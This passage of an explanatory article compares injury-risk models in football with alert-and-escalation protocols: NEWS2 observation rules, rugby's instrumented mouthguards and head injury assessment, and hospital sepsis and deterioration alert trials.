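It isn't clear which horizon is easiest to predict. The simpler classifiers that Catterall and colleagues tried got much worse beyond one day. *SoccerGuard* (2024), which describes another football injury model, reports its best results with short input periods and longer prediction periods. But those results also depended on a balanced dataset, and injuries are rare in a real squad.

*Informed Injury Prediction in Elite Football*, by Huth, Canal-Simón and colleagues, applies survival analysis to four seasons of data from FC Barcelona's women's team, measuring time in minutes played on a given day. The model estimates a higher injury risk for 90 minutes than for 70, which could help a coach decide how long a player should stay on, but it can't show how many days to monitor her.

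Huth and colleagues tested the model on a season it had not seen and retrained it every week, which is closer to real use than most tests. The AUC was 0.74. At the most cautious setting, the model caught 5 of 22 injuries, and about one in 18 of the rest days it recommended fell on a day when the player got injured. The University of Bonn's *AI Model Improves Injury Prediction in Women's Elite Football* (2026) notes that the days lost to those injuries outnumbered the days of needless rest, and suggests that such a model could help reduce injuries. But this comparison counts every injury the model caught as prevented. If a match counts as much as five training days, the study's figures imply that rest would have to prevent nearly half of the injuries it caught for the club to break even. The researchers also say that a rested player may simply get injured later.

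One player's season in that test shows why a window can be useful. Following the model would have meant resting her three times: on the day of an injury, two days before an injury, and once when no injury followed. With a one-day horizon, the flag two days early counts as a false alarm, but a physiotherapist using a three-day window would still have been watching her when the injury happened.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2026, according to ISGlobal (2026), the Barcelona institute that co-led the work. Its evidence still comes from one club and one new season. A doctor involved told the Catalan newspaper Ara that, until the predictions improve, it isn't possible to ask the coach to leave a player out of the next match on the grounds that she will get injured.

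Landmark models make a fresh prediction at fixed times, using only the data available by then. Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes (2026), in *When Minute-Resolution Monitoring Meets Session-Level Injury Labels*, tested this on elite women's football sessions, at six points from 10 to 60 minutes. Their main model, which used only sensor data from the session, had an AUC of 0.607 at 30 minutes but 0.367, worse than guessing, at 60 minutes. Another model reached 0.692 at 30 minutes with the same data. A version that also used workload, sleep and wellness data from before the session reached 0.784 at 20 minutes, but much of that earlier data was missing, and some sleep ratings may have been entered after the session. Only 22 sessions involved an injury, all from five players, and the records gave the date of each injury but not the minute. The researchers therefore say their scores do not forecast when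 an injury will happen and are not suitable as alerts.

A landmark three days after a flag would be more useful to a club because it would estimate the risk for a player whom staff had already restricted and watched. None of these studies included one, so for now a club has to base its monitoring windows on the examination and the calendar.

### How NEWS2 ties a score to observation

UK hospitals use a score to decide how often to observe a patient, without forecasting when the patient will deteriorate. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2, gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and adds two points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The intervals and responses below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), and the risk labels from its *Chart 2* (2017).

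| Score | Risk | Minimum observation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 in total | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to observe more often or escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | Low–medium | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, which reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
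| 5–6 in total | Medium | Every hour | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by clinicians competent in acute illness; care continues somewhere with monitoring facilities |
| 7 or more in total | High | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs the medical team, at specialist registrar level or above; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to high-dependency or intensive care |

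The college's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) adds deadlines. Staff should assess a patient within 60 minutes of a new score of 5 or 6, and within 30 minutes of a new score of 7 or more. If a patient in the higher band does not improve, a senior clinician should review them within 60 minutes. For that band, the guidance asks for observations every 30 minutes at first, but the chart requires continuous monitoring, so a hospital has to choose which to follow. A club that updates its protocol should withdraw the old version so that staff don't have conflicting instructions.

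According to the Royal College of Physicians (2017), a study of almost 200,000 sets of observations found that the score identified patients at risk of cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours better than 33 other scores. The evidence for the monitoring intervals is weaker, and they rest more on professional judgement, so a club can use the same structure but set its own intervals.

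Vital signs show a patient's current condition and can change within minutes, whereas an injury score is a forecast based largely on the player's past activity and injuries. How often staff observe a player should therefore depend more on the result of the physiotherapist's check than on the score.

### Rules for the window

NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, wants such hospital systems to define what staff measure, how often they measure it and which results trigger a response. A football club might set out what to measure and how often as follows.

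| Result of the first check | When staff look again | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Not confirmed | The morning after each session, until the horizon ends | Physiotherapist, with one question |
| Uncertain | Before and after the next session | Physiotherapist |
| Confirmed | Every morning and after each session, with a full examination on day 3 | Physiotherapist, and the doctor if there is no improvement |

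The physiotherapist should repeat whichever measurement was abnormal, at the same time of day and with the same equipment. Questionnaires alone may miss many injuries. Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes relied on players' own injury reports and found no injuries in one of two Norwegian teams in 2020. Catterall and colleagues had official injury records for what appears to be the same team, which listed 43 injuries over 2020 and 2021. The two results are only roughly comparable, because more of the 43 injuries occurred in 2021 than in 2020 and the studies filtered their data differently. The difference is still a good reason to examine the player as well as asking him.

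A case should move up a tier if the finding gets worse, if a new symptom appears or if the player has not improved by the reassessment. Staff can easily miss a lack of improvement because nothing draws their attention to it. They should be more careful about moving a case up because of one poor reading. The college stopped treating a single extreme measurement as equal to a total of 5 after an analysis found that escalating on it would increase workload by 40% and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. But a clinician who is worried about a patient can escalate whatever the score, and a physiotherapist who sees a player limping should be able to do the same.

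Teams also need to define recovery. Staff single players out when their readings are unusually bad, and some of that is chance, so the next reading will tend to look better even if nothing has changed. It therefore seems sensible to require two normal mornings in a row before closing a flag, with one supervised session between them that includes sprints near top speed. A reading is normal if it falls within the player's own day-to-day variation.

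A named clinician should close the case. The physiotherapist can close a flag he never confirmed, but the doctor should close a confirmed one, preferably after examining the player. If nobody has closed a case by the end of its window, it should go to the doctor as overdue.

When a monitoring window ends with no data, the response should depend on the reason. Under the NEWS2 guidance, staff who cannot take a measurement because they have no equipment calculate the score anyway and mark it incomplete. If they have the equipment but cannot get a reading, they respond immediately, since the failure may itself be a sign of serious illness. Missing data from players may also be a warning sign. In the Norwegian data, unanswered questionnaires were among the main predictors of injury, and Catterall and colleagues suggest that players may stop answering when they expect to get injured or have lost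 interest in monitoring and recovery. A broken GPS unit can wait until the next session, but a flagged player who has ignored three questionnaires needs a visit that day. In either case, the club should extend the window until somebody has examined the player and he has trained.

### Repeat flags on the same player

A model that scores players daily will often flag the same player several days in a row because its inputs hardly change. Two 28-day averages calculated a day apart share 27 of their 28 days. If staff treat every flag as new, one player can use up a weekly alert budget of four flags. It is better to add later flags to the open case without alerting the physiotherapist again.

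The closest hospital equivalent is in the NEWS2 guidance, where deadlines apply only to a score that is "new for the patient". For patients with a lung condition that always raises their score, a clinician sets a personal threshold at the first assessment and reviews it every day. Staff can ignore a familiar score only because someone is still checking the patient.

Silencing alerts can hide a player who is getting worse unless someone still checks the scores every day. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.60, a player scores 0.62 on Monday, and the physiotherapist finds nothing. The club silences further alerts for a week. The score then rises by 0.05 a day and reaches 0.82 on Friday without anyone being alerted. A rule that sends a new alert when the score rises by 0.10 in a day would not help, because the score never rises that fast. If the club instead measures the rise from the last score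 somebody checked, the alert goes out on Wednesday, at 0.72.

A new symptom should always lead to a new check, even if the risk score has not changed. Any silencing of the flag should end at the next reassessment, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

### Seven days with one player

The scores and measurements in this example timeline are invented. The threshold is 0.60, and the team plays away on Saturday. The player's hamstring strength normally varies by about 8% from day to day.

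| Day | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | The model flags him. The physiotherapist examines him that morning and finds pain of 3 out of 10 against resistance and strength 12% below normal. He confirms the flag and sets a reassessment for Thursday at 9:00. | 0.71 |
| 1, Tuesday | Half of the session, with no sprints. The physiotherapist asks about pain before and after. | 0.63 |
| 2, Wednesday | The squad has a day off, and the physiotherapist phones him. | None |
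| 3, Thursday | The physiotherapist repeats Monday's examination before a reduced session. | 0.48 |

What happens next depends on Thursday's examination.

| Day | If he has improved | If he has not |
|---|---|---|
| 3, Thursday | No pain, strength 4% below normal. He does a short session with the physiotherapist, including two or three sprints near top speed. | Pain still 3 out of 10, strength 11% below normal. The doctor examines him the same day, renews the restriction in writing and moves the case up a tier. |
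| 4, Friday | He wakes without symptoms, trains normally and travels. | The doctor decides whether he needs a scan, and the head coach learns before departure that he is out. |
| 5, Saturday | He plays, with any limit on minutes agreed that morning. | He stays at home for treatment. |
| 6, Sunday | The physiotherapist asks about symptoms. | The physiotherapist repeats the examination. |
| 7, Monday | The doctor examines him and closes the case if he finds nothing. | The doctor either diagnoses an injury and starts rehabilitation, or opens a second window with a new date. |

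The restrictions end on Thursday if he has improved, but the case stays open until Monday because the match is the first full test of the hamstring.

### When the score falls because the workload did

On Thursday the player's score is 0.48 in both versions, because he has done the same reduced training in both. The score has dropped well below the threshold, even if his hamstring is as sore as it was on Monday. A club that closed the case based on the score alone would let him sprint that afternoon and play on Saturday.

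The fall may also be temporary. For the footballer in the earlier workload example, the acute:chronic ratio dropped to 0.47 after the full restriction and rose to 1.27 after one normal week. A model that relies on this kind of input would give him its lowest risk score when he had trained least, and might flag him again soon after the case closed. In the rugby model, the type of session coming next mattered most, so a player's score may drop after Saturday because his next session is training. Staff should compare the new score with his score before a similar session.

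NEWS2 partly guards against the same problem by adding two points when a patient is receiving oxygen. Oxygen can bring the patient's saturation back to normal, and the added points keep the score from falling as if the patient no longer needed help. But the points are the same however much oxygen the patient receives. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* warns that a COVID-19 patient's need for oxygen may rise rapidly with no significant increase in the score, and tells staff to call a clinician about any increase in oxygen.

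A club can show the restriction next to the score, as in "0.48, on half sessions since Tuesday". The analyst can also rerun the model with the normal training planned for next week to see whether the flag would come back. This is only a rough guide, since the data used to build the model may include few players who returned from a similar restriction.

Relying on the score can also keep a case open for too long. A player's count of past injuries never goes down, so someone with a long injury history may stay above the threshold for months after his hamstring has recovered. The doctor should be able to close the case while the score is still high, provided the doctor has examined the player, the player has completed a normal session or match without symptoms, and the case record includes the score at closing.

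## Head-impact alerts in rugby

Elite rugby union already uses a complete escalation protocol for one kind of alert. A sensor in the player's mouthguard measures how sharply the head moves and triggers an alert when the measurement passes a fixed threshold. A doctor then has to find out whether the collision, which happened seconds earlier, did any harm. Although the alert doesn't come from a predictive model, the steps that follow it are the ones a club needs for any flag, and World Rugby, the sport's governing body, has written them down in unusual detail.

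### From collision to alert

*Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events* (Allan, Tooby and colleagues, 2024) describes how the mouthguards work. They fit closely over the upper teeth, so they move with the skull. An accelerometer measures linear acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and a gyroscope measures rotation, both 3,200 times a second. When acceleration along any axis passes 8 g, the device saves the data from 10 milliseconds before that moment to 40 milliseconds after. Software then calculates the peak linear acceleration at the head's centre of gravity and the peak angular acceleration, which is how abruptly the head started or stopped turning (in radians per second squared, rad/s²). The recorded event is called a "head acceleration event". A tackle to the chest can also cause one, because it jerks the head.

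If both peaks are high enough, the mouthguard sends an alert by Bluetooth to the side of the pitch. Under World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguard (IMG) protocol for Match Day Doctors*, the alert goes to the independent match-day doctor, who tells the match officials that the player must leave the field for an assessment. A newer version of the mouthguard also flashes red, so the referee can stop play at once. According to RugbyPass' *World Rugby to launch 'next phase' of player welfare technology* (2025), World Rugby planned to introduce this version at that year's Women's World Cup after a trial in the American league.

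World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguards Specification* requires 80% of laboratory readings to fall within 20% of the true value, so an approved device could show a 75 g impact as anything from 60 to 90 g. The specification recommends that data arrive within 30 seconds, but requires only that they arrive within five minutes of the end of each half, which would be too late to remove a player during play.

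The alert supplements clinical signs but does not replace them. A player who loses consciousness or cannot balance has a Criteria 1 sign and must leave the match for good, even if the mouthguard triggered no alert. Less clear signs (Criteria 2) lead to an off-field assessment, and an alert is another reason for one.

### From alert to closed case

The head injury assessment (HIA) has three main stages. The details below come mostly from World Rugby's *HIA Procedures, Frequently Asked Questions*.

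| Stage | When | What the doctor checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIA1 | During the match, in 12 minutes | Symptoms, memory, a short cognitive test, balance and visible signs | The player may return if everything is normal |
| HIA2 | The same day, within two hours of the match | A fuller set of tests of symptoms, memory, concentration and balance | An abnormal result supports a diagnosis of concussion |
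| HIA3 | After two nights, 36–48 hours later | Similar tests, plus a computerised cognitive test | Doctors confirm a concussion or rule it out |

A player who passes HIA1 can return to the match, but the case stays open. Everyone who has an HIA1 must also have HIA2 and HIA3, because symptoms can take a day or more to appear. Under the flow chart in World Rugby's *HIA Protocol 2024* (2024), the case closes only if both later assessments are normal and no doctor suspects a concussion. On most of the chart's routes, a concussed player can return 12 days after the injury at the earliest.

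Several rules make the assessment hard to avoid. The player cannot return until 12 minutes of real time have passed, so rushing the tests gains nothing. A player who has not reported to the officials by then is out of the match. A temporary replacement can come on even if the team has used all its substitutes, so the assessment does not leave the team a player short. Once a team's medical staff have called for an HIA1 and the referee has acknowledged it, their colleagues cannot cancel it. Coaches may not question it, and a player who refuses to cooperate counts as concussed.

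World Rugby says that before it introduced temporary replacements and a standard assessment, 56% of players later found to have a concussion had returned to play on the day of the injury, and that the figure is now below 8%. These are World Rugby's own figures and cover the whole protocol, so they don't show how much the mouthguards contributed.

### One alert per thousand impacts

The thresholds have changed several times.

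| Date | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2023 | 70 g and 4,000 rad/s² | 55 g and 4,000 rad/s² |
| In use by November 2024 | 75 g and 4,500 rad/s² | 65 g and 4,500 rad/s² |
| Considered in 2025 for women's domestic rugby | No change | 55 g and 4,500 rad/s² |

The launch figures come from reports that are not consistent. World Rugby's *Concussion Working Group Update* (2025) dates the first women's threshold to 2022 and pairs 55 g with 4,500 rad/s². It says the women's threshold rose to 65 g after WXV, the international women's tournament where the alerts debuted in late 2023.

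World Rugby aims for about one alert per 1,000 head acceleration events. This target limits the number of alerts and doesn't mean that one impact in 1,000 causes a concussion. *Peak Power* (Tierney, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the thresholds are based on how often such impacts occur in matches and have no direct link to concussion.

Allan and colleagues show why the sport needed to limit the number of alerts. In data from the 2022/23 English season, the linear acceleration threshold that best separated impacts leading to an HIA1 from other impacts was 24.3 g for men. It flagged 89% of the impacts that led to an HIA1 and correctly excluded 89% of the others. But Allan and colleagues estimate that if every player wore a mouthguard, thresholds that low would regularly produce more than 100 alerts in a men's match. At 12 minutes per assessment, those alerts would require more than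 20 hours of assessments for an 80-minute match.

World Rugby's chief medical officer, Éanna Falvey, makes the same argument in Six Nations Rugby's *Wider use of 'smart mouthguards' paints clearer picture for World Rugby*. He says that if the thresholds were too low, players and coaches would reject the system, and if they were too high, too few players with significant impacts would be screened. In the first half of 2024 there were 66 alerts in 99 matches, or one per 1,421 events. That is somewhat fewer than the one extra assessment per game that RugbyPass reported was expected at the launch.

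Alerts were much rarer in women's domestic rugby, with 15 in 72 matches. World Rugby had based the women's threshold on a projection from top-level internationals, where hard impacts are more frequent. At a rate of one alert per 1,000 events, the same matches would have produced about 27 alerts, so World Rugby considered going back to 55 g for women's domestic rugby.

Setting a different threshold for each level of competition makes sense for a budget but is hard to explain to a player. Under the proposal, a 60 g impact with enough rotation would send a woman off in a domestic league match, but the same impact would not send the same woman off in a top international. If doctors knew which impacts cause concussion, the threshold would presumably depend on the player and the impact, and hardly at all on the competition.

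### The change of March 2024

The alerts became part of the head injury assessment (HIA) in January 2024. *Beyond protection* (Haughey, Tierney and colleagues, 2026) reports that George Turner of Scotland was the first player to leave the field because of one, during the 2024 Six Nations. Two months later, World Rugby changed the procedure.

Under World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguard (iMG) update*, which applied from the weekend of 8 March, a doctor first checked the player on the field. If the doctor had any concerns, the player left for an HIA1. Otherwise the player carried on and had the HIA1 at half-time or full-time, followed by HIA2 and HIA3 as usual.

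World Rugby attributed the change to weak signals in some stadiums, which delayed alerts to the doctor. Coaches also applied pressure. RugbyPass' *Smart mouthguard protocols updated by World Rugby after teething problems* reports that Scotland's head coach, Gregor Townsend, was concerned that two key players had gone off after alerts and doctors had then cleared them. His complaint is understandable, since a team loses an important player for 12 minutes. But with thresholds based on a budget, many removed players will be fine, so two clearances are no evidence that the system failed.

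The interim rule kept every assessment but allowed a longer delay. A player with an alert just after half-time could pass a brief check and play for nearly 40 more minutes before a full assessment. This is a risk because the alerts are meant for players with no visible signs, who are the most likely to pass a brief check.

World Rugby called the change temporary, and it has probably lapsed, although there seems to have been no formal announcement of its end. The current instructions to match-day doctors again require removal, with no on-field check as an alternative, and RugbyPass described removal as the normal response in August 2025. The red light also shows which impact caused the alert, because it comes on at the moment of impact. Players who felt fine had sometimes questioned this because of the Bluetooth delay.

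### How well impacts predict removal and concussion

The sensors look far more accurate than the injury models described earlier. In men's rugby, the models that Allan and colleagues built from three measures of each impact had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the best Irish injury model. Recognising a hard collision after it has happened is easier than forecasting a muscle injury. The researchers also used video to decide which impact had led to a removal, choosing either the last one before the player left or the most significant one shortly before. This helped raise the models' AUC, because choosing the largest impact makes removals look more closely tied to large impacts than they may be.

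At the thresholds in use, the sensors flag few of these cases. Among the men's removals, 75 g alone flagged 11% and 4,500 rad/s² alone flagged 41%, so requiring both thresholds can have flagged at most 11%. Among the women's, 65 g flagged 25% and 4,500 rad/s² flagged 12.5%, but those percentages are based on only eight removals.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because doctors had already noticed something wrong with those players without an alert. The alerts are meant to catch the roughly 20% of concussions in elite men's rugby that go unrecognised on the field. Allan and colleagues cite a video review in which two-thirds of the missed cases had shown signs at the time. Better observation might have caught those, leaving perhaps 7% of all concussions that only a sensor could have flagged. A study that judges alerts against doctors' decisions to remove players cannot show how many of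 that 7% the alerts find.

Tierney and colleagues used 30 removals of men and 28 of women to look for a better single measure. They favour peak power, the fastest rate at which the head gains or loses energy in an impact. Its AUC was 0.96 for men and 0.92 for women. Peak linear acceleration, which the alerts already use, had an AUC of 0.95 for both, so the gain from switching would be small at best.

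Head-impact alerts can miss diagnosed concussions. In *Biomechanical Profiles of Diagnosed Concussions in Rugby Union*, Ward, Tooby and colleagues (2026) followed a French under-21 academy for two seasons and recorded three concussions in players wearing mouthguards. The players' highest readings ranged from 27.6 to 48.4 g and from 3,234 to 4,089 rad/s², and none would have triggered an alert. Two of the players showed no symptoms during the match and were diagnosed afterwards, and the alerts are meant to catch such cases. The third lost consciousness after a clash of heads that registered only 27.6 g. The device classed that signal as severely noisy, and the heavy filtering this requires may have lowered the reading.

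Ward and colleagues suggest that repeated smaller impacts may have contributed to the concussions. This is possible, but each of the three players had played at least one other match with a higher total load and no concussion. Three cases are enough to show that concussions happen below the threshold, but too few to estimate how often.

A Stanford study covers more concussions. According to UA.News' *Stanford study*, researchers compared 47 concussive impacts with 3,804 others across seven sports and found that linear acceleration was the best single predictor. They estimated a 50% risk of concussion at 100 g. The risk at rugby's 75 g alert threshold would be lower, which is consistent with many players passing their assessment after an alert, though figures pooled from other sports may not apply to rugby. The senior author co-founded a company that sells helmet pads.

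The most encouraging claim comes from France, where the top division adopted the mouthguards in November 2024. Le Rugbynistère (2026) reports that, according to the French rugby authorities, the mouthguards have helped detect 10% more concussions. The article gives no counts or method. If doctors previously recognised 80 of every 100 concussions during matches, a 10% increase would mean eight more, or two-fifths of those they had missed. That would be surprisingly good for thresholds that caught at most 11% of the English men's removals. Some of the increase may come from doctors and players taking head impacts more seriously, so confirming the claim would require a published count of concussions for which an alert was the only initial sign.

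### Players who opt out, and players without access

Players can decline to wear the mouthguard, but they then lose access to HIA1 and must leave the match permanently if anyone suspects a concussion. In RugbyPass' *'Non-existent in the women's game'* (2025), Falvey says several men have accepted this because they dislike the Bluetooth device, find it uncomfortable or don't want to know their results. He puts uptake among men in the mid to high 80s per cent, while at the 2025 Women's World Cup only two players, both with braces, were not going to wear one. He would like to make the devices compulsory but regards wearing them as a personal choice.

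The rule gives most players a good reason to wear the instrumented mouthguard, since a visible knock without it ends their match. But a player who is good at hiding symptoms may prefer not to wear it, because the sensor records impacts even when he shows no symptoms. Discomfort also puts players off, but it is easier to address. *Head Acceleration Event Exposure during Pre-Season Training in Elite Men's Rugby Union* notes that World Rugby also offers a thinner retainer with the same sensors, though it protects the teeth less.

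Le Rugbynistère argues that if professionals surrounded by doctors and cameras were playing on with undetected concussions, amateurs, who have neither the sensors nor a match-day doctor, are probably doing so more often. World Rugby is giving mouthguards to community players in several countries for a study that has recorded more than 100,000 events, according to its *Players Matters* newsletter (2026). The study will help set thresholds for typical exposure at each age, but it doesn't provide match-day doctors.

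### Who gets the alert and who may overrule it

Rugby league's Super League adopted live alerts in February 2026, with a red flash and the same thresholds as rugby union. TotalRL (2026) reports that the alert goes to the team's own medical staff, who then assess the player. Because the club employs these staff, they have the conflict of interest described earlier. The flash partly offsets this conflict because the referee, the opponents and the television audience can also see it, which would make it hard for a team doctor to ignore.

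In rugby union, the team doctor normally carries out HIA1 while the match-day doctor observes. If they disagree about a player who has been cleared, the match-day doctor can order another assessment or decide alone to remove the player, after discussing it at length with the team doctor. World Rugby lets each competition decide whether the match-day doctor must be independent and what independence means.

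Any suspicion of concussion is enough to keep a player off, even after a normal HIA1. But to overrule an abnormal result, the team doctor needs another explanation for it, such as an ankle injury that affected the balance test, and must consult the match-day doctor and record the reason.

World Rugby tightened the process further in 2025. Doctors must now keep their clinical judgement within set guidelines, and they receive a warning if they go beyond them. The match-day doctor takes part in decisions on both HIA1 and HIA2. A team doctor who wants to overrule an abnormal HIA3 needs the agreement of the original match-day doctor, who may be in another city by then. This makes clearing a player slower than keeping him out, which is reasonable because a wrongly cleared player could take a second blow to an injured brain.

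World Rugby also changed the word lists in the memory test and limited players to ten guesses, because some had learned the lists and were guessing freely from them. Doctors stopped discounting symptoms that a player had reported before the season. *Baseline Symptom Collection in Elite Rugby Union Players*, a 5,879-player study led by James Brown, supports that decision. It found that symptoms reported during an HIA were just as useful for diagnosis when they were not compared with preseason symptoms.

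### Reports on three weeks of impacts

An alert for one hard impact misses the player who takes dozens of moderate ones, which campaigners consider the larger problem. LBC's *New report calls for regular brain scans and longer contact-training breaks* describes a cross-party group in Britain that wants voluntary brain checks, more weeks without contact training and a central research dataset that includes mouthguard data. According to the group's report, 94% of current and former elite players are concerned about the long-term effects of head injuries.

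In October 2026 World Rugby launched a slower flag, the HAE (head acceleration event) Outlier Process. Each week it adds up each player's moderate impacts in matches over the past three weeks. Men with more than 36 and women with more than 23 are classed as outliers. When a player has no valid recording for a match they played, a model estimates the missing count, so a player who leaves the mouthguard out isn't recorded as having no impacts.

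The cut-offs are two standard deviations above the typical count in elite rugby. If the counts followed a bell curve, about one player in 44 would exceed them, but the real share may be higher because such counts often include a few very large values. World Rugby explained in its 2025 slides that it uses a statistical cut-off because it is not yet known how well the cut-off predicts clinical harm, so a count of 37 is not a diagnosis and a player with a count of 35 may still be at risk.

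The club's medical and performance staff review each outlier together, check for symptoms and inform the player. Anyone with symptoms enters the HIA. Otherwise World Rugby requires no rest or other change, and it describes the first 12 months as educational. It argues that a fixed rule would treat players with different problems alike. In an invented example, two players each have 40 moderate impacts, one from 80 contacts in three full matches and the other from 40 contacts in half that time. Missing one match would reduce the first player's total to about 27. The second has twice as many impacts per contact, so he probably needs a tackling coach.

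That is a good reason not to prescribe the response, but World Rugby could still require each club to choose a response and set a date to review it. Otherwise, a busy club can inform the player and change nothing. A flagged player's count will probably fall whatever the staff do, because it was unusually high when flagged. To find out whether the reports reduce exposure, World Rugby would have to compare flagged players with others who had equally high counts but whose clubs received no report.

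## Hospital alert protocols and what the trials found

Hospitals have already made the kind of comparison World Rugby would need. In a Saudi Arabian trial called SCREEN, software checked ward patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It ran on every ward in the trial, but at first nobody could see its alerts. About every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order. They could then compare patients whose alerts were visible to staff with patients whose alerts were still hidden.

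### The same alert, shown and hidden

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert and the response. A patient scores one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness, and two points within 12 hours trigger the alert.

A pop-up then prompts the bedside nurse to tell the medical team and record that a physician has received the message. When a physician opens the patient's file, another pop-up lets them indicate whether the patient's condition is consistent with sepsis. Choosing "yes" silences the alert for 24 hours, and "no" silences it for 12. If the physician chooses "remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", the pop-up returns the next time a physician opens the file. The physician decides on the treatment. Managers can see on a dashboard how many alerts staff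 have answered and how quickly.

The trial covered 60,055 ward admissions from October 2019 to July 2021. According to Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care research, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, and 3.1% when they couldn't. After statistical adjustment, however, the relative risk of death was 0.85 with visible alerts (95% interval 0.77 to 0.93), or one death avoided for every 206 patients screened. HealthDay's headline, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), is more definite than this evidence warrants.

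The adjustment matters so much because most of the hidden alerts came early in the trial and most of the visible ones came later, during the pandemic. In the visible group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden group, and more had weakened immune systems. If the later patients were more likely to die anyway, an unchanged death rate could conceal a real benefit. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the estimated benefit depend entirely on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic.

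What staff did after the alerts gives another reason for caution. The percentages below are for patients who triggered one.

| | Visible alert | Hidden alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Only about 15% of patients on wards with visible alerts triggered one. So for every 1,000 patients on those wards, about 11 more received early fluids and 13 more received new antibiotics, while the adjusted result implies about five fewer deaths. If the extra treatment alone explained this, it would have to save a life roughly every two or three times it was given, which is hard to believe. The alerts may also have helped in other ways, such as by speeding up treatment for patients who would have received it anyway.

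The extra attention may also have done harm. After adjustment, visible alerts were associated with 24% higher odds of an emergency call for a cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis, and 30% higher odds of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

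### A nurse between the alert and the ward

Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in Northern California, uses a system called the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, it calculates how likely a patient is to die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert, but ward staff don't see it. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospitals respond to these alerts.

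1. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reviews the patient's record.
2. The remote nurse calls the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients and can therefore go straight to the bedside. Someone fills this role day and night.
3. The rapid-response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician.
4. The physician can start a rescue protocol, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
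5. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff meet the programme's standards.

The model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches about half of the deteriorations. In the two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores directly on a dashboard. Kaiser switched to remote nurses for the other 19 hospitals, partly to spare ward staff from alert fatigue.

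Those 19 hospitals introduced the system at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers compared 15,487 stays that had an alert at hospitals already using the system to 28,462 stays at hospitals not yet using it in which it would have raised one. Within 30 days of the actual or would-be alert, 15.8% of patients died in the first group and 20.4% in the second. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for about every 26 alerts. The unadjusted death rate was lower after the system started than before at all 19 hospitals, although the last few to introduce it had very few alerts by the end of the study.

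The result is large and consistent, but only the first three hospitals started in random order, and care may have been improving for other reasons. A general improvement in care would probably also have helped ward patients who never triggered an alert, but their risk of death hardly changed (0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02). This is some evidence that the system itself helped, although these patients were less ill and had less to gain from better care.

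Escobar and colleagues say they can't determine what made the difference and can't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. They found no clinically significant change in how often staff measured vital signs, which therapies they gave or what patients had decided about resuscitation. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits the workflow and the collaboration between physicians and nurses as well as the software.

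Two earlier studies that Escobar and colleagues discuss suggest that the software alone isn't enough. In a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, patients went home sooner when clinicians could see their alerts than when the alerts were hidden, but just as many died or went to intensive care. Bedoya and colleagues automated an early warning score similar to NEWS2. Ward nurses largely ignored it, and deaths and intensive care admissions didn't change. The remote nurse is therefore a plausible explanation for Kaiser's better result, but nobody has tested this by running the same system with and without the nurse.

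### Fast answers and sicker patients

TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins, relies on the treating clinician to confirm each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at a Johns Hopkins hospital, describes it as a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis and managing its treatment. TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria.

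In a 2022 study at five hospitals, Adams and colleagues compared patients whose clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours with patients whose clinician did not. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that summarises the results, reports 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points (1.7 to 5.1) lower with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%).

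This comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the alert. It also doesn't show that answering faster saves lives, because nobody randomised how fast clinicians responded. Suppose that in one hospital, the speed of confirmation has no effect on patients. Its well-staffed wards confirm 80% of alerts in time, and 13% of their sepsis patients die, while its busy wards confirm only 40% in time, and 21% of their sepsis patients die.

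| | Well-staffed wards | Busy wards | Both | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 104 deaths among 800 | 84 among 400 | 188 among 1,200 | 15.7% |
| Not confirmed in time | 26 among 200 | 126 among 600 | 152 among 800 | 19.0% |

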